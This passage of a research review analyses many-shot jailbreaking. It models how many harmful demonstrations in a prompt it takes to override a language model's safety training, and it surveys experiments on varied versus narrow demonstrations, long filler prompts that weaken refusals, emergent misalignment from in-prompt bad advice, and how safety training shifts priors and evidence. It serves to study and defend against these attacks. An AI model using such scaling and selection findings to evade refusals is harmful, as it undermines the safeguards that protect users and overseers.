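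A constant discount such as κ can account for the gap equally well, but the two kinds of discount predict different results when training strengthens the disposition. The table starts from a model in which ten demonstrations are enough at a prior weight of one in a hundred, and it assumes that training changes only π. The last row is for comparison.

| How the cost grows | π = 10⁻² | π = 10⁻⁴ | π = 10⁻⁸ |
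|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (elimination with a ranking) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Linear in L (Bayesian, s = 0, any κ) | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Power of L, s = 0.5 | 10 | 40 | 160 |
| Power of L, s = 0.7 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Proportional to 1/π | 10 | 1,000 | 10 million |

The discount makes training considerably more useful. To raise the number of demonstrations needed from ten to a hundred, training must lower π to about 10⁻⁶ when s = 0.5 or about 10⁻⁴ when s = 0.7. Under the linear rule, it would have to lower π to 10⁻²⁰.

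Even so, the number of demonstrations needed, N*, grows slowly compared with 1/π. For small π, L is almost equal to log 1/π, so N* is proportional to a fixed power of log 1/π. The power is 1 for s = 0, 2 for s = 0.5 and about 3.3 for s = 0.7. This polylogarithmic growth is eventually slower than any positive power of 1/π, including its square root or cube root. In the row for s = 0.7, making the behavior a million times rarer multiplies N* by 100.

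The steering experiments are already evidence against a constant cost. To choose between the other rows, we need to know whether the discount is real and whether it would stay the same in a model with a stronger disposition, which depends on what causes the discount.

### Redundant demonstrations

The simplest explanation is that demonstrations repeat one another. Zhang and colleagues include this in their theory by subtracting a penalty for every pair of harmful demonstrations, with a larger penalty for pairs that are more alike.

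On Qwen3-VL 8B, eight text demonstrations from a single category of request produced a success rate of 43.5%, the same as four demonstrations in the standard comparison of prompt lengths, so about half of the eight seem to have added nothing.

But a penalty for every pair can't be right for long prompts, because the number of pairs grows roughly as n²/2 while the evidence grows as n. If each demonstration adds 1 nat and each pair subtracts 0.02, the net evidence peaks at about 50 demonstrations and falls to zero at about 100. Success rates on Claude 2.0 were still rising at 205 demonstrations, so redundancy must level off in a way the pairwise formula doesn't capture.

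An ideal Bayesian learner who expects similar demonstrations to come with similar responses should also discount the later ones, so the effect of redundancy is consistent with Bayesian learning. It violates only the assumption that the demonstrations are independent within each component. If redundancy is the main cause, the discount should be smaller when the demonstrations are more varied, for any given number of demonstrations n.

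### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

The discount could also come from the model updating imperfectly. Researchers have tested this mostly with coin flips and similar problems, where the correct Bayesian answer is known.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, argue that it is not. When the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian learner cannot learn from its own guesses. If a model has seen 50 coin flips and gives heads a probability of 0.7, it can generate 25 more flips itself and predict again. The new prediction may be higher or lower in any one run, but its average over many runs must still be 0.7. This is the martingale property, and a model that lacks it is treating its own guesses as new evidence.

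Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several OpenAI models up to GPT-4. When the models saw 50 coin flips and generated 25 more, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they generated 100, results fell outside that range more often. In a test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. The two models tested on short texts about symptoms and diseases also deviated from Bayesian behavior.

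The failures on long runs are the least surprising, as Falck and colleagues recognize. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each flip it generates, it has a 22% chance of going wrong at least once over 25 flips and a 63% chance over 100. A prompt full of demonstrations avoids this problem because someone else has written the examples.

Falck and colleagues' other test, which is more relevant to the discount, measured how quickly a model's uncertainty about the coin's bias shrinks as it sees more flips. A Bayesian learner's uncertainty should shrink at a known rate. It shrank more slowly for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, while the largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian rate. Falck and colleagues also compared the models with learners that count each flip as a fixed fraction of a flip, much as κ does. These learners are less certain than an ordinary Bayesian at every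 length, but their uncertainty eventually shrinks at the same rate. A slower rate therefore suggests a discount that grows with n, like Bigelow and colleagues', rather than a constant one.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reach a more favorable conclusion. All the models they tested started with a bias toward heads. Those without instruction tuning gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% even when the prompt described a coin with a different bias. Showing the models flips influenced them much more than describing the coin. Three flips improved the estimates considerably, and the models then updated in a broadly Bayesian way. Even after 100 flips, though, their estimates didn't fully reach the true bias. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the error to the initial bias and little to the updating.

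In one experiment, language models also gave older coin flips less weight than recent ones. The coin came up heads 75% of the time for the first 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. A standard Bayesian calculation, which weights all flips equally, did not fully match the models' estimates. A calculation that multiplied the weight of all earlier flips by a constant slightly below 1 at each new flip matched almost perfectly in some cases.

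If the same kind of forgetting applied to evidence for an unwanted behavior, with a factor of 0.95, the total evidence could never exceed 20Δ, whereas it grows without limit under Bigelow and colleagues' formula. For Δ = 1, overcoming 15 nats would take 27 demonstrations instead of 15, overcoming 19 nats would take 59, and overcoming 20 or more would be impossible. But forgetting is a sensible response to a coin that changes halfway through, so the experiment doesn't show that models forget as much when nothing changes.

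More recent evidence suggests that slow updating isn't universal. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open-weight models 100 coin flips, one per turn of a conversation, and compared their predictions with the exact Bayesian answer. The predictions of the smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while those of the larger ones, of up to 70 billion weights, frequently moved further toward 0% or 100% than the evidence supported. Putting the same flips in a single prompt could visibly change the predictions, especially for small models.

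A model that updates too strongly on evidence would need fewer demonstrations than an ideal learner. This fits what Bigelow and colleagues observed: Llama 3.1 70B began to match the questionnaire characters after only a few demonstrations, while the smaller models often needed more. Size may not fully explain the difference, since Gupta and colleagues found that the largest model in an older family, with 12 billion weights, was mostly worse than the smaller ones at learning a coin's bias from flips.

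Falck et al. and Gupta et al. disagree less than their titles suggest. Giving less weight to older coin flips makes the order of the flips matter, which violates the assumption behind Falck et al.'s test. In both sets of results, models update in the right direction but by a slightly wrong amount. Predicting how many demonstrations a behavior needs depends less on exact Bayesian updating than on whether the evidence adds up in a regular way, so a formula that discounts older evidence can be useful even if the model is not strictly Bayesian.

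### Copying circuits

A transformer can also pick up a pattern without weighing hypotheses. Some of its attention heads, called induction heads, find an earlier place in the text that resembles the current one and raise the probability of whatever came next there. If "B" followed "A" earlier, an induction head makes "B" more likely after the next "A".

Copying of this kind has a limit because the shares of attention that a head gives to different parts of the text add up to 1. Suppose that a head divides its attention between n demonstrations and other text that carries as much weight as 20 demonstrations, so that the demonstrations' combined share is n/(n + 20). If full attention would add 30 nats in favor of the unwanted behavior, then overcoming 10 nats takes 10 demonstrations, 20 nats takes 40 and 25 nats takes 100, while no number of demonstrations is enough to overcome 30. Doubling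 L from 10 to 20 nats quadruples the number of demonstrations needed, as it does with a discount of s = 0.5, but the two accounts make very different predictions for a model with a strong disposition.

Existing results are mixed on whether such a limit exists. Anil and colleagues saw no plateau even in their longest prompts. Dai and Patel found that GPT-OSS-20B resisted at every length they tested, though its training may only have raised L a great deal.

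Copying single words can't explain the questionnaire results, because the callous answers are evenly split between "yes" and "no". The model must respond to what the statements mean. Copying more plausibly explains some results on harmful requests. In Arora and colleagues' test, every demonstrated response began with the same short phrase, and the score was the probability of that phrase. An induction head could raise this score by copying the phrase, without changing the model's willingness to comply.

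Arora and colleagues also question Anil and colleagues' derivation of the power law from a simplified attention layer. They argue that curves that level off at both small and large n fit real models better than a pure power law, so the simplified layer must be missing the real mechanism. Their comparison supports this only modestly, because few of the differences in fit were significant.

### Averaging over unlike prompts

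The discount may partly result from averaging. If some queries are much harder to override than others, the average can follow a power law even though no single query does.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved when exponential decay on individual tasks produces a power law across a set of tasks. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of failing k times in a row is (1−p)^k, which falls exponentially. Yet over a whole set of tasks, minus the log of the average success rate within k attempts often falls as a power law, k^(−b), because the model soon solves the easy tasks and the average increasingly depends on the few that are almost impossible. Under mild conditions, this happens exactly when the density of tasks with a very small p is proportional to p^(b−1). For example,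 if p is spread evenly between zero and some maximum, b is 1.

The data fit this explanation. On 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests, the failure rate on each item fell exponentially with more attempts, while the average across items followed a power law for most models. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which complied with every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts. It had no group of nearly impossible requests, and its average failure rate fell faster than a power law.

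Extending this result from attempts to demonstrations is an inference, since demonstrations in a prompt are not independent trials, but the mathematics is similar. Suppose that every query has L = 10 and follows the simplified mixture curve, with no discount, and that Δ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across queries. Once n is above about 10, the average NLL is very close to 51.6/n, a power law with an exponent of 1. The average is 2.6 at 20 demonstrations, 1.3 at 40 and 0.65 at 80.

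In this example, the average NLL reaches 0.69 only at about 75 demonstrations, although half of the queries have already reached that level by 20. Using the average curve would therefore overstate the number of demonstrations a typical query needs almost fourfold.

The published averages are compatible with this account. On deceptive requests, the negative log of Claude 2.0's average compliance rate was 2.8 at 16 demonstrations, 1.7 at 32, 1.0 at 64 and 0.67 at 128, a drop of between a third and two fifths with each doubling. Bigelow and colleagues also note that their formula fits averages better than individual results. However, a discount that applied equally to every query could produce the same averages.

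Averaging probably doesn't fully explain the gap. An exact mixture limits the total NLL on every prompt, so it limits the average total too, but a power law with an exponent of 1 or less would eventually exceed that limit. Either the measured power law stops holding in longer prompts, or the models also depart from an exact mixture in some other way.

Measuring individual queries could settle how much of the discount is due to averaging. An experimenter would put each query after many random sets of demonstrations at each length and plot that query's log-odds against n. The plot should include only success rates below any ceiling, because a ceiling would flatten the lines by itself. If averaging produces the discount, the lines will be straight but have different slopes. If each line bends, later demonstrations affect the model less than earlier ones.

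## Which demonstrations carry the most information

A language model can learn a behavior from fewer demonstrations if they are well chosen, but the measured reduction is modest. In an experiment with personality questionnaires, three chosen demonstrations worked as well as ten random ones. The range of subjects covered can matter much more. When the query is about a new subject, many demonstrations from one narrow category may have no effect, while the same number of varied ones succeeds.

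### Minimal example sets for GPT-3

*Think Big, Teach Small* (Jaimovitch-López, Castellano-Falcón and colleagues, 2021) was the first study to examine machine teaching and language models together. The researchers wrote simple programs in a programming language with seven instructions, each program turning one string of 0s and 1s into another. They then computed the smallest teaching sets for some of these programs and put those sets into prompts.

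To find the sets, they used Telle and colleagues' method, which assumes a learner that prefers shorter programs. They searched 17,252 possible sets of examples, each with at most seven bits in total. For each of the eight programs in their main experiment, the smallest set contained one to three examples.

One of these programs prints the first character of its input. The assumed learner can identify it from a single example, with input 0 and output 0, because the program has only one instruction and no other program that short fits the example. A person would probably guess that the program copies the whole string. Another program prints 011 if the input starts with 0, 1 if it starts with 1, and 00 if it is empty. The assumed learner again needs only one example, with input 0 and output 011, although this example gives no information about the other two cases.

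The table gives the percentage of new inputs that the largest GPT-3 model got right, averaged over 300 programs of different lengths.

| Examples in the prompt | 1–2 instructions | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal set | 37 | 20 | 7 | 10 |
| Minimal set plus 2 | 47 | 39 | 19 | 19 |
| Minimal set plus 5 | 75 | 47 | 30 | 22 |

The minimal set was rarely enough, and accuracy mostly fell as the programs got longer. Thirty volunteers who attempted the eight main programs also did best on the shortest ones, but they scored lower on average than the largest GPT-3 model.

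These sets were minimal for the assumed learner, not for GPT-3, so the experiment measured how closely GPT-3's preferences matched program length in one language. A set chosen for GPT-3 might have worked better. The teacher was in much the same position as one who does not know the learner, and Dasgupta and colleagues showed that such a teacher can in general do no better than choosing examples at random.

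GPT-3 is several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but later studies have repeatedly found the same preference for simple rules. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (Wang, 2024) found that models did much better on concepts with a short logical definition. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) gave GPT-4 examples that fitted both a simple and a complex logical rule, and GPT-4 applied the simple one to new cases. It used the complex rule when only that rule fitted the examples.

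*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why models would prefer simple rules. Training a model to predict each item from the ones before it is equivalent to training it to compress the whole sequence, and good compression penalizes both errors and complicated rules. However, *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) found that models could infer rules in simple settings but struggled to find the simplest correct explanation in complex ones.

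### Choosing by likelihood ratio

In the two-component mixture, the best demonstration has the largest Δ, meaning it is the most probable under the unwanted component relative to the wanted one. In *PICLe*, Choi and Li applied this idea to questionnaires about 99 characters, many of them harmless, such as someone who loves literature. They estimated the ratio by comparing the original model with a copy fine-tuned on statements about the character.

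With no demonstrations, Llama 2 7B chat gave the answer that fitted the character 65.5% of the time. Three random demonstrations raised this to 79.7%, and the three with the highest ratios raised it to 88.1%. Ten random demonstrations gave 87.9%.

Much of this advantage came from avoiding statements that the character would reject. The random demonstrations included such statements, each paired with the answer "no". When Choi and Li drew only from statements that the character would endorse, three random demonstrations scored 91.5% and the best three scored 93.1%. Selection by likelihood ratio then raised the score by 1.6 percentage points, compared with 8.4 before.

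Under the theory of elimination, demonstrations whose answers are all "yes" cannot eliminate the rule "always answer yes". A model that followed this rule would have scored only about 50%, but Llama 2 scored 91.5%, so it must have ranked the character above the rule from the start. A character that conflicts with the model's training might rank lower.

Choosing statements for their variety did not help. With three demonstrations, this method scored 78.2%, slightly below choosing them at random. This makes sense because every query in the test concerns the same trait, so the model has no other subject to generalize to.

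### One altered example in linear regression

In one well-understood setting, a single chosen example can give complete control over the model's prediction. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) studies small transformers trained only on linear regression. Each prompt contains M examples. Each example pairs an input x, a list of 20 numbers, with a label y, a fixed weighted sum of those numbers. The model must predict the label of a new input.

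For a simplified transformer with one layer, the prediction has the form

prediction = (1/M) · Σ yᵢ·k(xᵢ, x_query),

where k measures how closely an example's input is aligned with the new one. Every label enters the sum in proportion, and nothing limits its size. Suppose that there are 40 examples, that 39 of them contribute 80 to the sum, and that k is 4 for the remaining one. To make the model predict 10, the sum must reach 400, so the remaining label must be 80. Anwar and colleagues proved that replacing any one example in this way can produce any prediction at all.

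The label of 80 would stand out because most true labels lie between −9 and 9. The attacker can instead keep an ordinary label and change the input. The method resembles that of Zhu's teacher, who overshoots the target to cancel a wrong prior.

Anwar and colleagues also trained transformers with the same architecture as GPT-2 on the task. Changing one example's input was usually enough to bring the prediction close to the chosen value, but when only labels were changed, several examples had to be altered. Altered examples that worked on the one-layer model did not produce the chosen prediction on these larger models. Altered examples often failed to transfer even between two large models that differed only in their random starting weights. Longer prompts were more resistant to a fixed number of altered examples, but not to a fixed proportion.

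The result shows that the transformer architecture doesn't guarantee a minimum number of examples, but it is weak evidence of how many demonstrations would override a language model's training. The attacker knew the model's weights and the query, and could use numbers of any size, whereas a callous "yes" can't be made more extreme. These regression models also had no trained disposition against the chosen answer, so the experiment has no counterpart to L. It is only about how large Δ can be when examples are unrestricted.

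### Narrow and varied subjects

Anil and colleagues tested whether demonstrations on one subject carry over to another. They gave Claude 2.0 deceptive requests after demonstrations of compliance with other kinds of requests. When all the demonstrations came from the discrimination category, the model continued to refuse. When they came from every category except deception, it complied about as often as it did after demonstrations of deception. Most of the other categories showed the same pattern.

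Teaching sets, which are sets of examples that rule out every rule except the intended one, offer an explanation. Demonstrations of complying with harmful requests about discrimination rule out "refuse all harmful requests", but they fit both "comply only about discrimination" and "comply with everything". Suppose the narrow rule has a prior probability of 0.01 and the general rule 0.0001. Both rules make the demonstrations equally probable, so the narrow rule stays 100 times as likely however many demonstrations the prompt contains, and the general rule's probability can never exceed about 1%.

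A demonstration on another subject changes this ratio. If the general rule leads to compliance there 99% of the time and the narrow rule 1% of the time, one such demonstration makes the two rules almost equally likely. A second makes the general rule about 98 times as likely as the narrow one. Here Δ depends on what the earlier demonstrations leave undecided, and even a few varied examples can carry more information than any number of similar ones.

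Varied demonstrations still cannot rule out the rival rule "comply with everything except deception", because no demonstration on another subject can contradict it. If Claude 2.0 was weighing rules of this kind, it must have given this one very little weight to begin with, as we would expect from a learner that prefers simple rules.

*Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) formalizes a related idea for learners that must produce valid strings in a language but need not identify it. A set of examples certifies success if all the languages that still fit it share infinitely many strings, because the learner can safely produce those. By analogy, demonstrations about discrimination settle how to respond to further requests about discrimination, because the rules that still fit the demonstrations agree on those requests, but not how to respond to requests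 about deception.

Similarity could also explain Anil and colleagues' result. A varied set of demonstrations is more likely to include some that resemble the query, and the model may rely mostly on those. *PICLe* provides some support for this, since choosing the demonstrations most similar to the query raised the score from 79.7% to 84.6%. An experimenter could separate the explanations by removing every demonstration that closely resembles the query from the varied set and testing whether the set still works.

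### Broad misbehavior from narrow examples

Some models do generalize from a narrow subject. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts how this first appeared in fine-tuning, when Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also lied and gave dangerous medical advice in unrelated conversations. Afonin and colleagues later produced this effect, called emergent misalignment, using only examples in a prompt.

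Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested what makes such examples effective. They put eight pieces of bad advice, about either risky investments or extreme sports, in front of 64 questions mostly on other subjects. The same advice appeared in one version as an assistant's answers to earlier questions and in the other as excerpts from documents.

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned responses more often after the demonstrations than after the documents, by 30.0 percentage points for investments and 31.6 points for sports. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The difference persisted when Liu and colleagues removed every question with any connection to money or physical danger. On the remaining questions, the rates were 28.6% with demonstrations and 1.1% with documents for investments, and 31.4% and 1.4% for sports. For example, when asked about loneliness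 after a move abroad, the model recommended cutting off existing friends only if the bad advice had appeared as demonstrations.

The mixture could explain this contrast. A helpful assistant and a reckless one could both receive a document containing bad advice, so the document is weak evidence about which one is answering. Bad advice that the assistant itself gave earlier is strong evidence. Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction following would also explain their results, because a model that continues whatever pattern it sees will misbehave after bad examples and behave well after good ones.

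Eight examples about money affected answers about friendship, but demonstrations about discrimination did not affect responses to requests about deception. The experiments used different models and tasks, which may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues' questions were harmless, so the demonstrations did not have to overcome refusals. An adviser who is reckless in general may also be a more familiar character than one who is reckless only about money, which would give the general rule a larger initial weight.

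If the general and narrow rules both fit the examples, more examples on the same subject should not change the balance between them, and the rate of misbehavior should level off below 100%. On Gemini, the investment examples had the strongest effect when there were two to eight of them. With more examples, the effect weakened as refusals became more common, which a fixed balance between the two rules can't explain.

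Grok 4.1 showed a smaller effect of about 11 points for investments. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none, and a set of open-weight Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples. Only some models, therefore, generalize broadly from narrow demonstrations.

In fine-tuning, examples can also make misbehavior narrower. *Conditional misalignment* studied remedies such as mixing harmless data into the training set. Models treated this way can behave well on ordinary tests but still misbehave when a test contains cues from the original training. The harmless examples are inconsistent with misbehaving everywhere, but a model can fit them and still misbehave when those cues appear.

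### Mixing harmful and harmless demonstrations

A demonstration of compliance could teach a model to comply with any request, or only with the kind shown. To compare these possibilities, Dai and Patel varied the share of demonstrations that were harmful. On Llama, OLMo and Gemma, the share made a difference even when the total number of demonstrations was the same, so the models learned more than just that the assistant complies.

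Dai and Patel then kept the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones. They fitted the formula

log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁·log(N_h + 1) + β₂·log(N_b + 1),

where N_h and N_b are the numbers of harmful and harmless demonstrations. The table gives β₂ and what it implies for the odds of complying with a harmful request when the prompt gains 31 harmless demonstrations.

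| Model | β₂ | Change in odds from 31 harmless demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.201 | −50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.178 | −46% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, final version | −0.012 (not significant) | −4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | +12% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, after supervised training only | +0.092 | +38% |

In the simplest mixture, β₂ would be zero, because the wanted and unwanted components both answer ordinary requests. The final version of OLMo fits this prediction. An earlier version, taken after supervised training but before preference training, became more compliant with harmful requests after seeing harmless ones answered. This effect disappeared after preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse responses.

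On Llama and Gemma, harmless demonstrations reduced compliance. Llama complied with 33.8% of the harmful requests when given no demonstrations, but with only 15.8% when given 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations in random order. Dai and Patel suggest that the harmless examples reinforce the character of a helpful and harmless assistant. They might also take attention away from the harmful examples, but that alone would not push compliance below the level with no demonstrations.

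The order of the demonstrations also mattered, which would not happen if a model were simply summing independent evidence. With 32 demonstrations of each kind, rearranging them changed the compliance rate by up to 35 percentage points on Gemma, 19 on Llama and 13 on OLMo. Demonstrations closer to the query generally had more influence, as recent coin flips did in Gupta and colleagues' experiment.

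Models can also learn the form of a demonstrated answer without learning to comply. When every demonstrated answer began with the same cheerful offer to help, about half of Llama's refusals began with it too, but Gemma's almost never did. This strengthens the earlier doubt about Arora and colleagues' results on harmful requests, which depended on such an opening phrase.

### Length or evidence

Compliance could also rise with more demonstrations because the prompt gets longer. In the mixture's notation, L would then shrink as the prompt grew, whatever the prompt contained.

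Kim and colleagues make the strongest case that a prompt's length matters more than its content. They filled long prompts with different material and tested Llama and Qwen models on 50 harmful requests. The overall pattern was similar whether the same space held 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful demonstrations. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones, and so did meaningless filler text. One example repeated throughout the prompt worked better than hundreds of different ones. Demonstrations on many subjects did not consistently work better than demonstrations on one.

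These results show that a long prompt can weaken refusals even when it contains no examples of the unwanted behavior. They are less informative about what demonstrations add, because the main tests began with an instruction that already pushed toward harmful answers, which would leave demonstrations less room to have an effect. With a neutral instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length, so the filler may have made them more likely to follow the instruction. With only 50 requests, moderate differences between kinds of material could also be due to chance.

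Dai and Patel's results suggest the opposite, even though both groups tested Llama 3.1 8B. In one comparison, they rewrote the harmful requests as harmless ones with similar sentence structure, and shortened the harmless demonstrations to match the harmful ones in length. The share of harmful demonstrations still had a large effect on Llama, OLMo and Gemma, so length can't explain the effect.

The two sets of results may apply to different prompt lengths. Dai and Patel capped each demonstration at 2,000 characters, so 128 of them would total at most about 64,000 tokens. Kim and colleagues saw the sharpest rise near 131,000 tokens, the limit of the models' context windows. Length may matter most near that limit, and evidence may matter more in shorter prompts.

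Other experiments, with shorter prompts, also suggest that the content of demonstrations matters apart from their number or length. Anil and colleagues compared narrow and varied sets with the same numbers of demonstrations, and only the varied sets worked on deceptive requests. Liu and colleagues asked Gemini to continue in the manner of either harmful or safe documents of nearly identical length. The harmful documents led to misaligned answers 54.3% of the time, and the safe ones never did.

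A full test would vary evidence and length separately, with a neutral instruction throughout. To vary the evidence, the experimenter would replace harmful demonstrations with matched harmless ones and keep the length constant, as Dai and Patel did. To vary the length, the experimenter would keep the demonstrations constant and add neutral text. This text could also separate the demonstrations from the query, so the experimenter would need to test it both before and after the demonstrations. A rise in compliance when the text comes before the demonstrations would indicate an effect of length, while a fall only when it comes after them would indicate that distance matters.

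The personality questionnaires allow an even closer comparison, because reversing every demonstrated answer leaves the prompt's length and nearly all its words unchanged. If the demonstrations act as evidence, callous answers should make the model more callous on the next statement and kind answers should make it less callous, whereas both would leave it equally callous if length were responsible.

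## What safety training changes

Safety training makes unwanted behavior less likely before a model sees any demonstrations. Researchers disagree about whether it also weakens the effect of each demonstration. Most measurements suggest it doesn't, but in one 2025 experiment, fine-tuning removed nearly all the effect of up to 48 demonstrations.

### A rarer behavior or weaker evidence

Training can raise the crossover point, N* = (L/Δ)^(1/(1−s)), either by lowering the prior weight π, which raises L, or by lowering Δ, the evidence per demonstration. Halving Δ has the same effect as doubling L, which requires roughly squaring π. If later demonstrations count as much as earlier ones, cutting Δ to a tenth raises N* from 10 to 100, an increase that required a π of about 10⁻²⁰ in the earlier example. Reducing Δ to zero removes the crossover altogether, whereas lowering π only delays it unless π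 reaches zero.

The power law, NLL = C·n^(−a) + K, has a similar contrast between the level C and the exponent a. In the earlier example with C = 20, a = 0.5 and no floor, lowering a to 0.4 raises the number of demonstrations needed from about 830 to about 4,500. At 340 tokens per demonstration, that is 1.5 million tokens, too many for a million-token window. Training would have to more than double C, to 46, to have the same effect. It could also prevent the crossover by raising the floor K above 0.69.

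### Ordinary training

Anil and colleagues measured the power law at several stages of ordinary post-training, during supervised learning and then reinforcement learning. They used the insult task for both and added deceptive requests for reinforcement learning. At every stage, demonstrations still lowered the NLL of the unwanted response. Training raised C but did not reduce a or significantly shift K.

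The paper is inconsistent about how training changes the "intercept" of the power law, which increases according to the main text but decreases according to the caption under the plots. The NLL rose, which means the unwanted response became less likely. According to Schaeffer, a co-author, fine-tuning increased the number of demonstrations needed but left the scaling laws the same.

Reinforcement learning can also make all of a model's probabilities more extreme, which would raise the NLL of unlikely responses even if the model's dispositions stayed the same. To check this, Anil and colleagues recalculated the insult NLLs after flattening or sharpening Claude 2.0's probabilities by various amounts. The best setting reversed only a small part of the increase in NLL during training, so this effect was probably not the main cause of the increase.

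A higher C can still provide useful protection. Raising log C, the intercept on log-log axes, by 1 multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by e^(1/a), which is 7.4 for a = 0.5. Anil and colleagues accept that this might be enough for a model with a limited context window, but they worry that windows keep growing and that other ways of weakening refusals can bring C back down.

### Training on prompts that contain demonstrations

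Ordinary training data may include few long prompts full of bad examples, so Anil and colleagues also trained models on such prompts directly. Each prompt contained between one and ten demonstrations. The demonstrated queries, the demonstrated answers and the final query could each be harmless or harmful, which gives eight combinations. The final response was always good. The researchers trained the models on up to about 1.07 billion tokens of this data, then tested them with up to 30 demonstrations.

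The result was the same as for ordinary training. The unwanted response became less likely when the prompt contained no demonstrations, and C rose, but the exponent barely changed. After enough training, the model already gave the good response without demonstrations, and adding demonstrations of good responses no longer made it more likely.

Reinforcement learning on similar prompts also raised C without changing the exponent. This experiment used a smaller model, identified as Claude Instant in the first version of the paper by Anil and colleagues. The prompts with demonstrations replaced the part of the training mix that normally teaches harmlessness. Varying their share of the mix, up to half, made no qualitative difference.

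Under the two-component mixture, the exponent would change if training lowered π and left Δ alone. Suppose that training raises L from 10 to 20 and that Δ stays at 0.2. Between the first and the thirtieth demonstration, the NLL falls from 9.8 to 4.0 before training and from 19.8 to 14.0 after it. Both falls are 5.8 nats, but that is 59% of the starting value before training and only 29% after it, so the line is flatter on log-log axes. For the slope to stay the same, the NLL would have to fall by 11.7 nats after training, which means each demonstration would have to lower it by about twice as much as before.

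Taken literally, a higher C with the same exponent means that both L and Δ rose. The published curves are not precise enough to establish this. The NLLs for insults lie roughly between 100 and 160 nats, and much of that comes from unpredictable wording. When the starting values are so large, adding a constant to a curve looks much like multiplying it by a constant. But a large drop in Δ would have flattened the curves noticeably, and Anil and colleagues did not see this.

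### Priors and knowledge in small models

Arora and colleagues tried to separate the two possibilities with the small models (8 million to 114 million weights) they had trained on text from five random processes. They fine-tuned the models on text from only one process, treated the other four as the unwanted behaviors, and then used examples in the prompt to bring those behaviors back. They fitted the Bayesian law before and after fine-tuning to estimate separately each process's prior weight and P₊, the probability that the model gives to a process's own examples once it has identified the process.

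P₊ measures how well the model has learned a behavior. Lowering it delays the crossover and also limits how often the model can produce the behavior, however many demonstrations the prompt contains. Suppose that training reduces P₊ from 0.8 to 0.4 while P₋, the probability of the same answer under the other component, is 0.1. The evidence per demonstration falls by a third, from κ log 8 to κ log 4, where κ is the efficiency, and the model can give the answer at most 40% of the time.

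Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning strongly changed the prior weights but had little effect on P₊. The prior stayed near its old value until the amount of fine-tuning data passed a threshold, then shifted abruptly to the favored process. This threshold was higher for larger models, but P₊ for the unwanted processes fell at about the same amount of data in models of every size.

Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse texts, had a broader effect, lowering P₊ for all five processes, including the favored one. This can happen because the method rewards a wider gap between the better and worse texts, which can occur even while both become less likely. The four laws also fit less well, with a typical error of about 3% of the average probability before any fine-tuning, about 7% after supervised fine-tuning and over 8% after preference optimization.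 The parameters fitted to preference-trained models are therefore less reliable.

Arora and colleagues tested whether the same holds for a real model by comparing Llama 3.1 8B Base, which has only had pretraining, with the post-trained Instruct version. On three personality questionnaires and a set of harmful requests, Instruct had lower prior weights on the unsafe behavior. But with enough demonstrations, the unsafe behavior's share of the fitted distribution approached its maximum in both models. Arora and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning changes the prior but not the model's knowledge, possibly because developers use much less computation for it than for pretraining.

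The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. If both models eventually reach the maximum, Δ is above zero in both, but it may differ between them. With the same prior, a model with a Δ of 0.1 also reaches the maximum, but it needs five times as many demonstrations as one with a Δ of 0.5. The fitted values can't fully settle the question either, because the data often determine κ and P₋ poorly.

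### Rarer but easier to single out

Wolf and colleagues suggest that post-training may even raise Δ. They repeated their Llama 2 13B experiment on the pretrained model and estimated Δ at 1 to 2 nats per sentence, about a fifth of their estimate for the chat version. After a single disagreeable sentence, the pretrained model produced some disagreeable responses, while the chat model's responses were all still agreeable. They conjecture that reinforcement learning makes an unwanted behavior rarer but also easier to distinguish from the model's usual behavior.

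Safety training could make callous answers rarer without demonstrations but easier to elicit with them. Suppose training lowers the wanted component's rate of callous answers on the questionnaire from 10% to 1%, while the unwanted component's rate stays at 90%. Each callous answer in the demonstrations then adds 4.5 nats of evidence for the unwanted component instead of 2.2. If π stays at one in ten thousand, the model gives callous answers about a tenth as often without demonstrations, but the crossover comes after about two demonstrations instead of four. A developer who tested the model only without demonstrations would see a clear improvement and miss the earlier crossover.

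If training lowers π while raising Δ, the two effects can cancel. For example, lowering π from about 5% to one in three million raises L from 3 to 15 nats, and a fivefold rise in Δ would then leave the crossover unchanged.

The evidence for the conjecture is thin. It comes from two behaviors, disagreeableness and opposition to immigration, in one pair of models, with ten sampled texts per estimate. Differences in style also affect Wolf and colleagues' estimates of Δ, and these differences could be larger for the chat model, whose usual style is further from the plain statements in the data.

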